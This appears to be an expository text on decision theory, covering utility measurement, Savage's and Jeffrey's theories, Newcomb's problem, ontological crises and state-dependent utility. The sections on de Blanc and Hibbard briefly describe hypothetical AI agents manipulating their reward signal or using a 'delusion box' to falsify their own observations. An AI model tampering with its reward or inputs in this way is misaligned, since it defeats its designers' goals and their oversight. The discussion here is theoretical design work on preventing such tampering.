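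Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection, which he had earlier formalized, to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal. Squaring every lottery's expected utility leaves the walker's ranking unchanged, so her preferences alone don't establish that carrying the umbrella is 0.8 of the way up a scale of well-being rather than 0.64. Choosing 0.8 because it fits the averaging formula assumes that we have already decided to use a function that averages.

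Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) suggest that Sen's objection got little scrutiny for a long time. Economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept it without examining it further, and those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome named the missing link Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as high an expectation of her good. If her preferences also follow what is good for her, the utilities derived from her preferences among gambles measure that good. The hypothesis rules out aversion to risk in goodness. If 0.6 were the true measure of how good carrying the umbrella is for the walker, then the gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome would be better for her than carrying it, and her indifference would be a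 mistake about her own good. Weymark grants that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether Harsanyi's argument is missing a link between utility and well-being. Sen and Weymark assume that "well-being" refers to a precise quantity, which utility may or may not match. Greaves argues that the word has been indeterminate between several quantities. If so, utilities from gambles are as good a way as any to make it precise, and Harsanyi has done as much as anyone could coherently ask. This reply is strongest where nobody can say how to measure well-being without gambles. If people can give stable ratings of how much better one thing is than another, those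 ratings provide a second scale to compare with utility, though it is debatable whether they measure well-being.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes took a position between the two camps. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), he held that utilities represent differences in strength of preference but still have an empirical connection to choices. Experiments can test whether this connection holds.

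### Comparing felt and choice-based utility

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure the utility of money with gambles since about 1950. *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati, 2017) describes a change from confidence in expected utility theory and the measurements based on it in the 1950s to scepticism about both from the mid-1970s. One difficulty was that different methods gave different utilities when they should have given the same ones.

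Abdellaoui and colleagues compared choice-based utilities with direct judgements of strength of preference. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and excluded three who gave erratic answers. The students considered imaginary sums of thousands of francs (a franc was worth about 17 US cents), because utility is too close to a straight line for small sums. They first had to find a sum t₁ that made these two gambles equally good:

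- a ⅓ chance of t₁, otherwise 1,000 francs
- a ⅓ chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000 francs

If the students maximise expected utility, then

⅓U(t₁) + ⅔U(1,000) = ⅓U(5,000) + ⅔U(2,000)

and therefore U(t₁) − U(5,000) = 2(U(2,000) − U(1,000)). The researchers then put t₁ in place of the 5,000 and asked for a new sum t₂, and so on up to t₆. The right-hand side is the same every time, so the sums rise in equal steps of utility. The steps stay equal even if a student gives the ⅓ chance too much or too little weight, as long as she does so consistently, because only the factor of 2 changes.

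To measure utility without gambles, the researchers asked participants for a sum whose advantage over t₁ felt as strong as t₁'s advantage over 5,000 francs. They repeated this to get another series of equal steps. Both series start from 5,000 francs and t₁, which averaged 8,048 francs.

| Average sum, in francs | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From gambles | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
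| From felt strength | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211), but the felt-strength sum was higher at every step, and by about 12% at the last. Abdellaoui and colleagues think that the students overweighted the two starting sums and that this error carried through the series. The answers also varied widely, with standard deviations of almost 15,000 francs at the last step, and the comparison covers only group averages. There was therefore no clear gap between the two scales, but the experiment does not rule out a moderate one.

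Answers to the different gambles were less consistent with each other. For 34 of the students, the researchers also found the sure sum that each considered as good as a ⅔ chance of t₆ and a ⅓ chance of 5,000 francs. By the expected utility equation, this sum should lie two thirds of the way up the scale, at step 4. The average answer was 13,329 francs, which is below even step 3, and its difference from step 4 was highly significant. With a ⅓ chance of t₆, the average was 10,011 francs, which was not significantly different from the predicted step 2.

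Abdellaoui and colleagues resolved the conflict with prospect theory, a rival to expected utility in which people weight probabilities unevenly. Earlier studies had found that people give a ⅓ chance a weight of about ⅓, but a ⅔ chance a weight of only about 0.51. With these weights, no significant differences remained among the measurements. The correction is approximate because it assumes the same weights for every student.

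Uneven weighting of probabilities could also explain the walker's ratings. If she gives a 0.8 chance a weight of only 0.6, the gamble is worth 0.6 to her on the satisfaction scale, the same as carrying the umbrella, and the explanation needs no second kind of utility. But uneven weights violate independence, so this explanation predicts that she will break the axioms in other choices, while the explanation that stretches her satisfaction scale predicts that she won't.

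### Spacing from inconsistent choices

Someone who faces the same choice many times may not always choose the same way. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, uses this inconsistency to measure utility without gambles. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test language models for the expected utility property.

In the model, an outcome's utility is not a fixed number. At each choice, it takes a new value from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the agent chooses the option whose value is higher at that moment. If the values of x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chance of choosing x over y is the chance that this difference is positive:

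P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An even split means that the two means are equal, and a more lopsided split means that they are further apart.

Suppose each of the walker's options has a variance of ½, so that the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. If she chooses carrying the umbrella over getting wet 94.5% of the time, the gap between their means is 1.6, because Φ(1.6) = 0.945. If she chooses staying dry unburdened over carrying the umbrella 65.5% of the time, that gap is 0.4. With getting wet at 0, carrying the umbrella is at 1.6 and staying dry unburdened is at 2. The model then predicts that she will choose staying dry unburdened over getting wet 97.7% of the time, which we can check.

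Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted frequency unchanged, and so does adding a constant to all the means. The means therefore have an arbitrary unit and zero, like utilities from gambles. If each outcome can have its own standard deviation, three outcomes give too few frequencies to determine the spacing, so the method needs more outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to 8,965 pairs. They asked a model to choose between the outcomes in each pair 20 times. If the model picks the same outcome all 20 times, that pair shows only that the gap is large, so the size of the gap has to be estimated from comparisons with outcomes in between.

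A lottery can enter the model as one more option. Let L be an even chance of staying dry unburdened or getting wet. The average over its prizes is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. If the walker has the expected utility property on this scale, L should also have a mean of 1, and she should choose carrying the umbrella over L 72.6% of the time, since Φ(0.6) = 0.726. If she chooses it 78.8% of the time instead, the gap between the two means is 0.8. L then has a mean of 0.8, which is 0.2 below the average over its prizes, so the property fails. If we rescale so that the best outcome is at 1, L is at 0.4 and the average over its prizes is 0.5.

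This result depends on the assumption that the noise is normal. Choices show only which of two momentary values is higher, and applying any increasing function to all the values preserves their order. The same choice frequencies therefore fit an agent whose momentary utilities are eᵁ, or 1 − e^(−0.41U), where U is the normal variable. The table gives the average utilities in each case, rescaled so that getting wet is 0 and staying dry unburdened is 1.

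| Momentary utility | Carrying the umbrella | Lottery L | Average over L's prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (normal noise) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| eᵁ | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1 − e^(−0.41U) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The failure is about three times as large in the second row and disappears in the third, although the walker's choices are the same in all three. A mismatch for one lottery can therefore come from the wrong spacing rather than a broken axiom. Further lotteries can help distinguish these causes, because the same change of spacing must work for all of them. For example, if the third row is right, the walker should choose the umbrella only half the time when the alternative is a 0.86 chance of staying dry unburdened and a 0.14 chance of getting wet.

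## How a world model turns actions and events into lotteries

In the umbrella problem, we told the walker that the chance of rain was 0.3. Outside casinos and laboratories, people are rarely told the probabilities. A walker usually has to build the lotteries herself from the acts available to her, her beliefs about the weather and her knowledge of what umbrellas do.

### Acts, states and outcomes

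The standard method comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). A state is a way the world might be that affects how the agent's acts turn out but that she doesn't control. The states exclude one another and together cover every possibility. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent's beliefs assign each state a probability.

So far we have assumed that the umbrella keeps the walker dry in any weather. Suppose instead that a storm would blow it inside out, and that she divides the 0.3 chance of rain among drizzle, steady rain and a storm.

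| | No rain (0.7) | Drizzle (0.15) | Steady rain (0.1) | Storm (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry but carrying | Dry but carrying | Dry but carrying | Wet |
| Leave it at home | Dry and unburdened | Wet | Wet | Wet |

To find the probability of an outcome under an act, we add up the probabilities of all the states in which the act leads to that outcome. If A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s, the lottery is

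L(o) = the sum of P(s) over all states s with A(s) = o

Taking the umbrella therefore gives [0.95: dry but carrying, 0.05: wet], because 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.95. Leaving it gives [0.7: dry and unburdened, 0.3: wet]. With utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 as before, taking it has an expected utility of 0.76 and leaving it has 0.7. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* averages utility over the states directly, using the formula Σ P(s)u(A(s)). The result is the same because states that lead to the same outcome have the same utility, so we can add their probabilities.

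The walker's world model enters this table in two places. The probabilities above the columns are her beliefs about the weather, and the entry "wet" under the storm reflects her belief that a storm would ruin the umbrella. If she isn't sure of that, she can split the column into storms the umbrella would survive and storms it wouldn't. If she thinks these are equally likely, her chance of getting wet with the umbrella falls to 0.025, and the expected utility of taking it rises to 0.78.

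Suppose she goes back to the original table and looks at the sky. She believes that dark clouds come before every storm, 70% of steady rain, 40% of drizzle and 10% of dry afternoons. She multiplies these by the probabilities of the states and gets 0.07 for dark clouds and a dry afternoon, 0.06 for drizzle, 0.07 for steady rain and 0.05 for a storm, which add up to a 0.25 chance of dark clouds. If she sees them, she divides each number by 0.25, and the four states get probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.2, in the same order. The same calculation for a sky without dark clouds gives 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.

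| Expected utility | Before looking | Dark clouds | No dark clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Leave it at home | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

The evidence changes the lotteries, and in one case it changes what she should do, but her utilities for the three outcomes stay at 1, 0.8 and 0. If she looks first and then chooses the better act, her expected utility is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.79. The value of looking is 0.03, the difference between this and her expected utility from taking the umbrella without looking.

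Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, and his axioms require preferences between all functions from states to outcomes. One of these functions leaves the walker wet when it doesn't rain and dry without an umbrella in a storm. Nothing she could do would have these results, so it is unclear what a preference for or against this function would mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

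Ramsey had already sketched a way to get from preferences to beliefs in 1926. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he began with prospects of the form "x if p, y otherwise" and looked for a proposition p that the agent considers as likely as not. This p must also be ethically neutral, meaning that she doesn't care whether it is true except for the prizes that depend on it. Suppose she prefers x to y but is indifferent between "x if p, y otherwise" and "y if p, x otherwise". Then

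P(p)u(x) + (1 − P(p))u(y) = P(p)u(y) + (1 − P(p))u(x)

and since u(x) and u(y) differ, P(p) must be ½. The proposition can now do the work of a fair coin in measuring her utilities, and the utilities reveal her other beliefs. Suppose that carrying the umbrella is as good to the walker as being dry and unburdened if the next bus is late and wet otherwise. If she doesn't otherwise care about the bus, she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it will be late.

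In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much easier way than Savage's to derive an agent's beliefs, by combining both kinds of uncertainty. Their acts assign to each state a lottery with stated probabilities, as if the result of a horse race decided which roulette wheel to spin. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) shows that an agent who randomises between ordinary acts produces acts of this kind. The walker did so when she tossed a coin to decide about the umbrella. If the umbrella works in any weather, the toss gives her an even chance of carrying it or getting wet if it rains, and an even chance of carrying it or being dry and unburdened if it doesn't. Applying her 0.3 probability of rain turns this act into the same lottery we got earlier by reducing the coin toss. The stated probabilities make her beliefs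 easier to derive, but the derived probabilities are unique only if we assume that her utility for an outcome doesn't depend on the state.

### Outcomes that already contain beliefs

Evidence leaves utilities unchanged only if the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. In Thoma's example, a person is deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The year is worth 200 to her if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying in her home town is worth 100. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, the expected utility of going is 110, so she should go.

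Thoma calls this table "hopelessly underspecified" because the person also cares, for instance, about whether she will have enough money. Suppose a year on a seaworthy boat is worth 240 with enough money and 80 without it, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that she will have enough. The 200 in the table is 0.75 × 240 + 0.25 × 80, an average that depends on her beliefs about money. If bad news about her savings lowers the 75% to 50%, the 200 becomes 160. If a year on an unseaworthy boat is worth 20 with or without enough money, the expected utility of going falls to 90, and she should stay at home. Only her beliefs have changed, though the change could be mistaken for her liking sailing less.

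The decision theorist James Joyce proposed that the description of an outcome leaves something out if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it. Savage used "grand world" for a decision problem that specifies everything that might matter to the agent. Nobody can write one down, so people solve smaller problems that lump many possibilities together. Joyce holds that this is rational to the extent that the agent is justified in believing the grand-world problem would have the same solution.

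Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, makes the lumping explicit. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each proposition has a desirability. If we can list the fully specified ways w in which a proposition X could be true, its desirability is

V(X) = Σ P(w given X) × V(w)

For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true, this implies an averaging rule:

V(X or Y) = (P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

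Valuing "A Democrat wins in 2028", for example, requires such an average. Suppose someone considers three candidates possible and values their victories as follows.

| Democratic winner | Probability | Probability given a Democratic win | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Candidate B | 0.15 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Candidate C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 80 |

A Democratic win then has a desirability of 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 56. The party's overall chance of winning doesn't affect this number, because halving each candidate's chance of winning leaves the conditional probabilities the same. But if A withdraws and the other two candidates' chances stay in the ratio of three to one, the desirability drops to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50, although the person's opinion of each candidate hasn't changed. The 60 for candidate A is also an average, taken over the things A might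 do in office.

In Jeffrey's theory, the level of detail doesn't affect the value of an act, provided the coarse desirabilities are correct averages. In the boat example, the detailed calculation with the original beliefs is 0.375 × 240 + 0.125 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, the same as before. Thoma calls this feature partition invariance and notes that Savage's theory lacks it. This is why Joyce thinks small-world problems are easier to justify in Jeffrey's theory.

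Beliefs hidden in outcomes also make it harder to compare the values of different agents. When Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between two observations about the world, the prompts didn't describe the rest of the world, so each model had to fill it in from its own beliefs. They list this as a limitation, and give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured and so assigns a comparatively low utility to the news that it has been.

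Jeffrey's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that two models agree that a cure for cancer is worth 100 and that receiving $5,000 adds 2, and neither expects to receive the money. One thinks the chance that a cure exists is 1%, and the other thinks it is 99%. For both, "cancer has been cured" has a desirability of 100. But "you receive $5,000" has a desirability of 0.01 × 100 + 2 = 3 for the first model and 0.99 × 100 + 2 = 101 for the second. The second model therefore chooses the money, although it values complete outcomes just as the first does. A researcher who sees only the answers might conclude that it cares less about cancer. Mazeika and colleagues report little distortion of this kind in practice, but they think that giving all models the same baseline would strengthen comparisons.

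### Evidential and causal lotteries

"The walker leaves the umbrella at home" is also a proposition, so Jeffrey's formula gives it a desirability. If the umbrella works in any weather, the formula becomes

V(leave) = P(rain given leave) × V(wet) + P(no rain given leave) × V(dry and unburdened)

This has the same form as Savage's calculation, but it uses the probability of rain given the act. *Risk*, another chapter on decision theory, removes this difference by assuming that the states are independent of the acts. Then P(rain given leave) equals P(rain), and the desirability of an act equals its expected utility.

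Independence can fail even though umbrellas don't affect the weather. Suppose the walker's knee tends to ache before rain, and the ache makes her more likely to take the umbrella. She takes it on one day in three. It rains on 60% of those days and 15% of the others, or 30% of days overall. The chance of rain given that she leaves the umbrella is 0.15, so leaving it has a desirability of 0.85, while taking it has a desirability of 0.8. According to Jeffrey's formula, she should leave it, because leaving it is evidence of dry weather.

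Evidential decision theory follows the principle behind this calculation and evaluates an act by conditioning on it. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, so the probability of anything the act can't influence stays the same. On the causal calculation, the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever she does, so leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7, and she should take the umbrella.

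Defenders of evidential theory can reply that the walker knows whether her knee aches. Once she takes that into account, she learns nothing more about the weather from her choice, and the two theories agree. The reply works only if she can observe whatever links her choice to the state, and Newcomb's problem is designed to make this difficult. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

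An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains £1,000. A predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. Let her utility equal the number of pounds she receives. In the causal column of the table, her probability that the closed box contains the million is 50%.

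| | Evidential lottery | Expected utility | Causal lottery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | [0.99: £1,000,000, 0.01: £0] | 990,000 | [0.5: £1,000,000, 0.5: £0] | 500,000 |
| Both boxes | [0.01: £1,001,000, 0.99: £1,000] | 11,000 | [0.5: £1,001,000, 0.5: £1,000] | 501,000 |

Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, and causal theory recommends taking both. The causal recommendation holds for any probability q that the million is there, not just an even chance, because taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The evidential recommendation holds whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

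The case for taking one box is that people who take one almost always leave with £1 million, while people who take both almost always leave with £1,000. The case for taking both is that whether the million is in the box is already settled. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both, whatever he saw. Causal theorists grant that people who take one box end up richer, but say that the predictor gave them a better pair of options and that each of them passed up £1,000.

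The expected utility property can't settle this dispute, because both theories use the same utilities and value each lottery at the average utility of its prizes. They differ in which lottery they assign to each act. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't help, because they are about preferences between lotteries and apply only after each act has been assigned a lottery. So a world model needs both probabilities for facts and a rule for supposing that the agent acts in a way she may not in fact act.

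### When the world model changes

The expected utility formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, so the world model and the utility function must use the same list of outcomes. New evidence usually changes only the probabilities of the listed outcomes, but sometimes an agent learns that the list was wrong.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of its environment, including the states and objects it contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If they replace its classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The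 agent can now predict better, but its utility function has no values for the states it predicts.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because an agent's builders usually care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

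De Blanc proposes to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If φ(t given s) is the weight that the translation gives to the old state t for the new state s, the new utility function is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) × U_old(t)

This has the same form as the expected utility equation, with each new state treated as a lottery over old ones. The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models have the same structure, the translation should match their states one to one. To find it, de Blanc also uses a translation from the old model to the new one. We can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the starting state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. A good pair of translations makes these predictions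 match the new model's own as closely as possible, does the same with the models swapped, and also preserves what the agent expects to observe.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other places have a utility of 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. A computer search started from random translations and settled on several different answers. This was the best of ten runs:

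| Place in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Place 1 |
| 2 | Place 2 |
| 3 (middle) | Place 2 with weight 0.503, place 3 with weight 0.496 |
| 4 | Place 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Place 4 (right end) |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, which fits our intuition about what the agent should want. The method works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old place 2, the middle of the new corridor would get a utility of about 0.5, even though an agent there may be quite certain where it is. The 0.5 arises because there is no fact about whether the middle is the place the agent used to want, and it isn't obvious that averaging is the right response to that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes infeasible when there are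 many.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) deals with the same problem at the design stage, aiming to prevent agents from deceiving themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that many agents with utilities defined over their observations would use a "delusion box", a device that changes what they observe, to give themselves the best possible inputs. Hibbard's agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from that belief.

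The utility of a history of actions and observations is then the average utility of the possible hidden facts, weighted by their probability given that history. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the dogs being content, with utility 1, and 0.1 to their not being content, with utility 0, the history has a utility of 0.9. A film of happy dogs would raise this number only if the agent took it as evidence that the real dogs are content.

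The designer can't define utility over the model's states in advance, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Hibbard proposes that the designer instead write specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, which the agent later matches to structures in the model it has learned. For example, a person's name, address and photograph might identify that person. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects the approach to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world, but not in arbitrary environments. He supports it with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for any broad class of agents. De Blanc's difficulty also remains in the matching step, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a match when the new model divides up the world differently.

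### Utilities without complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, blames part of the problem on the assumption that utility functions assign values to complete descriptions of the world. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, that a utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and that a computer could calculate this number to any desired accuracy. Under this view, an agent that cares about beauty would need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski acknowledges that he may be attacking a straw man, since he has encountered the whole view only in conversation.

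His alternative is Jeffrey's theory, in a version with axioms by Ethan Bolker. We introduced desirability as an average over fully specified ways for a proposition to be true, but the Jeffrey–Bolker version doesn't require any such ways to exist. The agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities directly to events, and we can always divide an event further by adding detail. The averaging rule must still hold whenever we divide an event, but neither the whole nor its parts are more basic. An agent that cares about tables can therefore learn about quarks, add events that involve them, and keep its old desirabilities as long as the new and old numbers together satisfy the averaging rule.

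Demski also argues that the reductive view excludes reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as a string with a 0 for every day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1, but if the string is all zeros, it searches forever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. So no program can calculate this utility function for every history.

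The agent can still calculate expected utilities. Suppose it starts with a 0.2 probability of never pressing the button, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on of pressing it on the first, second, third and later days. The chance of an eventual press is 0.8, and the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After one day without a press, the remaining probabilities are 0.4 for a later press and 0.2 for never, so the chance of a press is ⅔ and the expected utility is about 3.3. After two days it is 0, and after three about −3.3. Each update takes a little arithmetic and never requires the utility of an infinite history. (Such an agent would of course press the button at once and get the 10.)

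Demski doesn't claim that this solves the puzzle behind the example, in which an agent puts off pressing the button forever. He prefers an approach based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, so that nobody can easily exploit them with bets. Such an agent could also procrastinate forever while still believing that it will eventually press the button.

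In a long comment on the post, a reviewer agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but finds the proposed solution incomplete. A full account would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that agents of this kind behave well. In De Blanc's corridor, for example, the averaging rule requires the desirabilities of the agent's old and new propositions to be consistent, but the agent still needs probabilities that connect the old places to the new ones. It also has to decide whether it cares about the difference between two new places that it used to treat as one.

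The reviewer also thinks we can keep utility functions. A suggestion in another comment on the post is to define utility over a large-scale description of the world, with people and objects in it, and let the agent learn microscopic physics as a more detailed account of how that world behaves. Demski doubts that human values are tied to one fixed large-scale description, because people switch between different ways of describing what they care about.

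In the button example, the review questions whether we need preferences that no program can calculate. Such preferences can leave an agent without a best plan. For example, if every day of waiting adds a small bonus, pressing tomorrow is always better than pressing today, but never pressing is worst of all. The review also describes a case in which Demski's method fails. Suppose we choose a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite record of days. But the chance that the agent ever presses the button is the chance that a random program halts. No algorithm can calculate that chance to arbitrary accuracy, so the expected utility can't be calculated either.

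Demski replied that he wanted to allow for every coherent preference to avoid excluding any that humans have. He later conceded that the post makes a weak case against utility functions and shows only that one view that includes them has a plausible, perhaps more useful, alternative.

Other readers disagreed about which theory is closer to how people think. One wrote that he judges an action by how likely its various results are and how good each would be, and that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework seems to leave this out. Another didn't notice himself assigning values as a separate step. When he was choosing between a video game, some work and the piano, a change in how attractive an option seemed felt to him like learning more about what would happen.

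## Whether beliefs and values can be recovered from choices

The neighbour who sees the walker set out without an umbrella can't tell whether she expects a dry day or hates carrying umbrellas. He could offer her many other choices, and decision theorists have asked whether all of an agent's choices together would be enough to tell her beliefs from her values. This is hard because expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

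### Reading beliefs off bets

Savage solved this by looking at bets. Suppose the walker can choose between £10 if it rains and £10 if a coin lands heads twice in a row. The prize is the same, so if she prefers the bet on rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage used this preference to define "more likely". Coin tosses can then be used to measure her probability of rain. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on two heads in two tosses, but prefers betting on at least three heads in four tosses to betting on rain, her probability of rain is between 1/4 and 5/16. Bets on longer series of tosses narrow the range.

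Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents her order of likelihood. This function and a utility function, which is unique up to positive affine transformation, together represent her preferences between acts.

This result relies on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet for an outing with friends. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can be one of Savage's outcomes, but "I have a bathing suit" can't, because the suit is worth more if the friends go to the beach than if they go to the tennis courts.

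Two of Savage's axioms express part of the assumption that an agent's utilities don't vary from state to state. The first requires that if she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers it given any event, unless she is indifferent between all her options given that event. The second requires her bets to rank events by likelihood in the same order whatever the stakes. But both axioms constrain only her preferences, and Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that she can satisfy them even if her utilities do vary.

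### Two walkers who always choose alike

The walker in our example gives rain a probability of 0.3. A second walker gives it a probability of 0.5, but she cares less than the first about what happens to her on rainy days and more about what happens on dry ones. Her utilities are the first walker's multiplied by 0.6 in rain and by 1.4 in dry weather.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
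| First walker's probabilities | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Second walker's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The two walkers assign each act the same expected utility because, for every prize in every state, probability times utility is the same for both. For example, carrying the umbrella in rain contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the first walker and 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 for the second. They therefore rank all acts alike, including any bets on the weather that the neighbour might invent.

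In general, let P be the agent's probability function and u her utility function. Choose any other probability function P′ that gives a positive probability to the same states, and let

u′(x, s) = (P(s) / P′(s)) × u(x)

Then P′(s)u′(x, s) = P(s)u(x) for every prize x and state s, so the new pair gives every act the same expected utility as the old one. Utility that varies with the state is called state-dependent. In the example, the factors are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

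Writing out the products shows how much the state-independence assumption adds. Suppose that every outcome could occur in every state, as Savage's theory requires.

| Probability × utility | Wet | Dry but carrying | Dry and unburdened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| No rain | 0 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The rows are proportional, in a ratio of 3 to 7. If we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, this ratio must come from the probabilities, which are therefore 0.3 and 0.7. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, treat such a table as a joint distribution over states and prizes. They find that, for an agent with complete preferences, state independence amounts to probabilistic independence, meaning that the joint distribution is the product of its two margins. We can tell from the walker's choices that her table has this form,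 but not whether the row factors are her probabilities alone or her probabilities multiplied by how much she cares about each kind of day.

If the walker cares at all which prize she gets when it rains, the neighbour can still conclude that she gives rain some positive probability. According to Baccelli, this is the only kind of conclusion about beliefs that Savage's axioms support without the extra assumption.

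This does not matter if the neighbour only wants to predict the walker's choices, because the products are enough for that. Some decision theorists have proposed recovering nothing more. But if he is deciding whether to take his own umbrella and thinks she knows more about the weather than he does, he needs her probability of rain.

### The husband and the operation

Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Money may be worth much less to him if she dies, so he might prefer to bet on her survival even if he doesn't think survival is more likely.

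In Baccelli's detailed version of the case, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion on her chances of survival. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. In all four versions below, x dollars are worth x to him if she survives. The versions differ in how much he values money if she dies.

| Mr Smith, if she dies | Utility of x dollars | His probability of survival | What his bets suggest |
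|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | Different orders of likelihood for different stakes |
| Renounces money | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Cares about nothing | Constant | 1/2 | She will certainly survive |
| Enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Survival has a probability of 2/3 |

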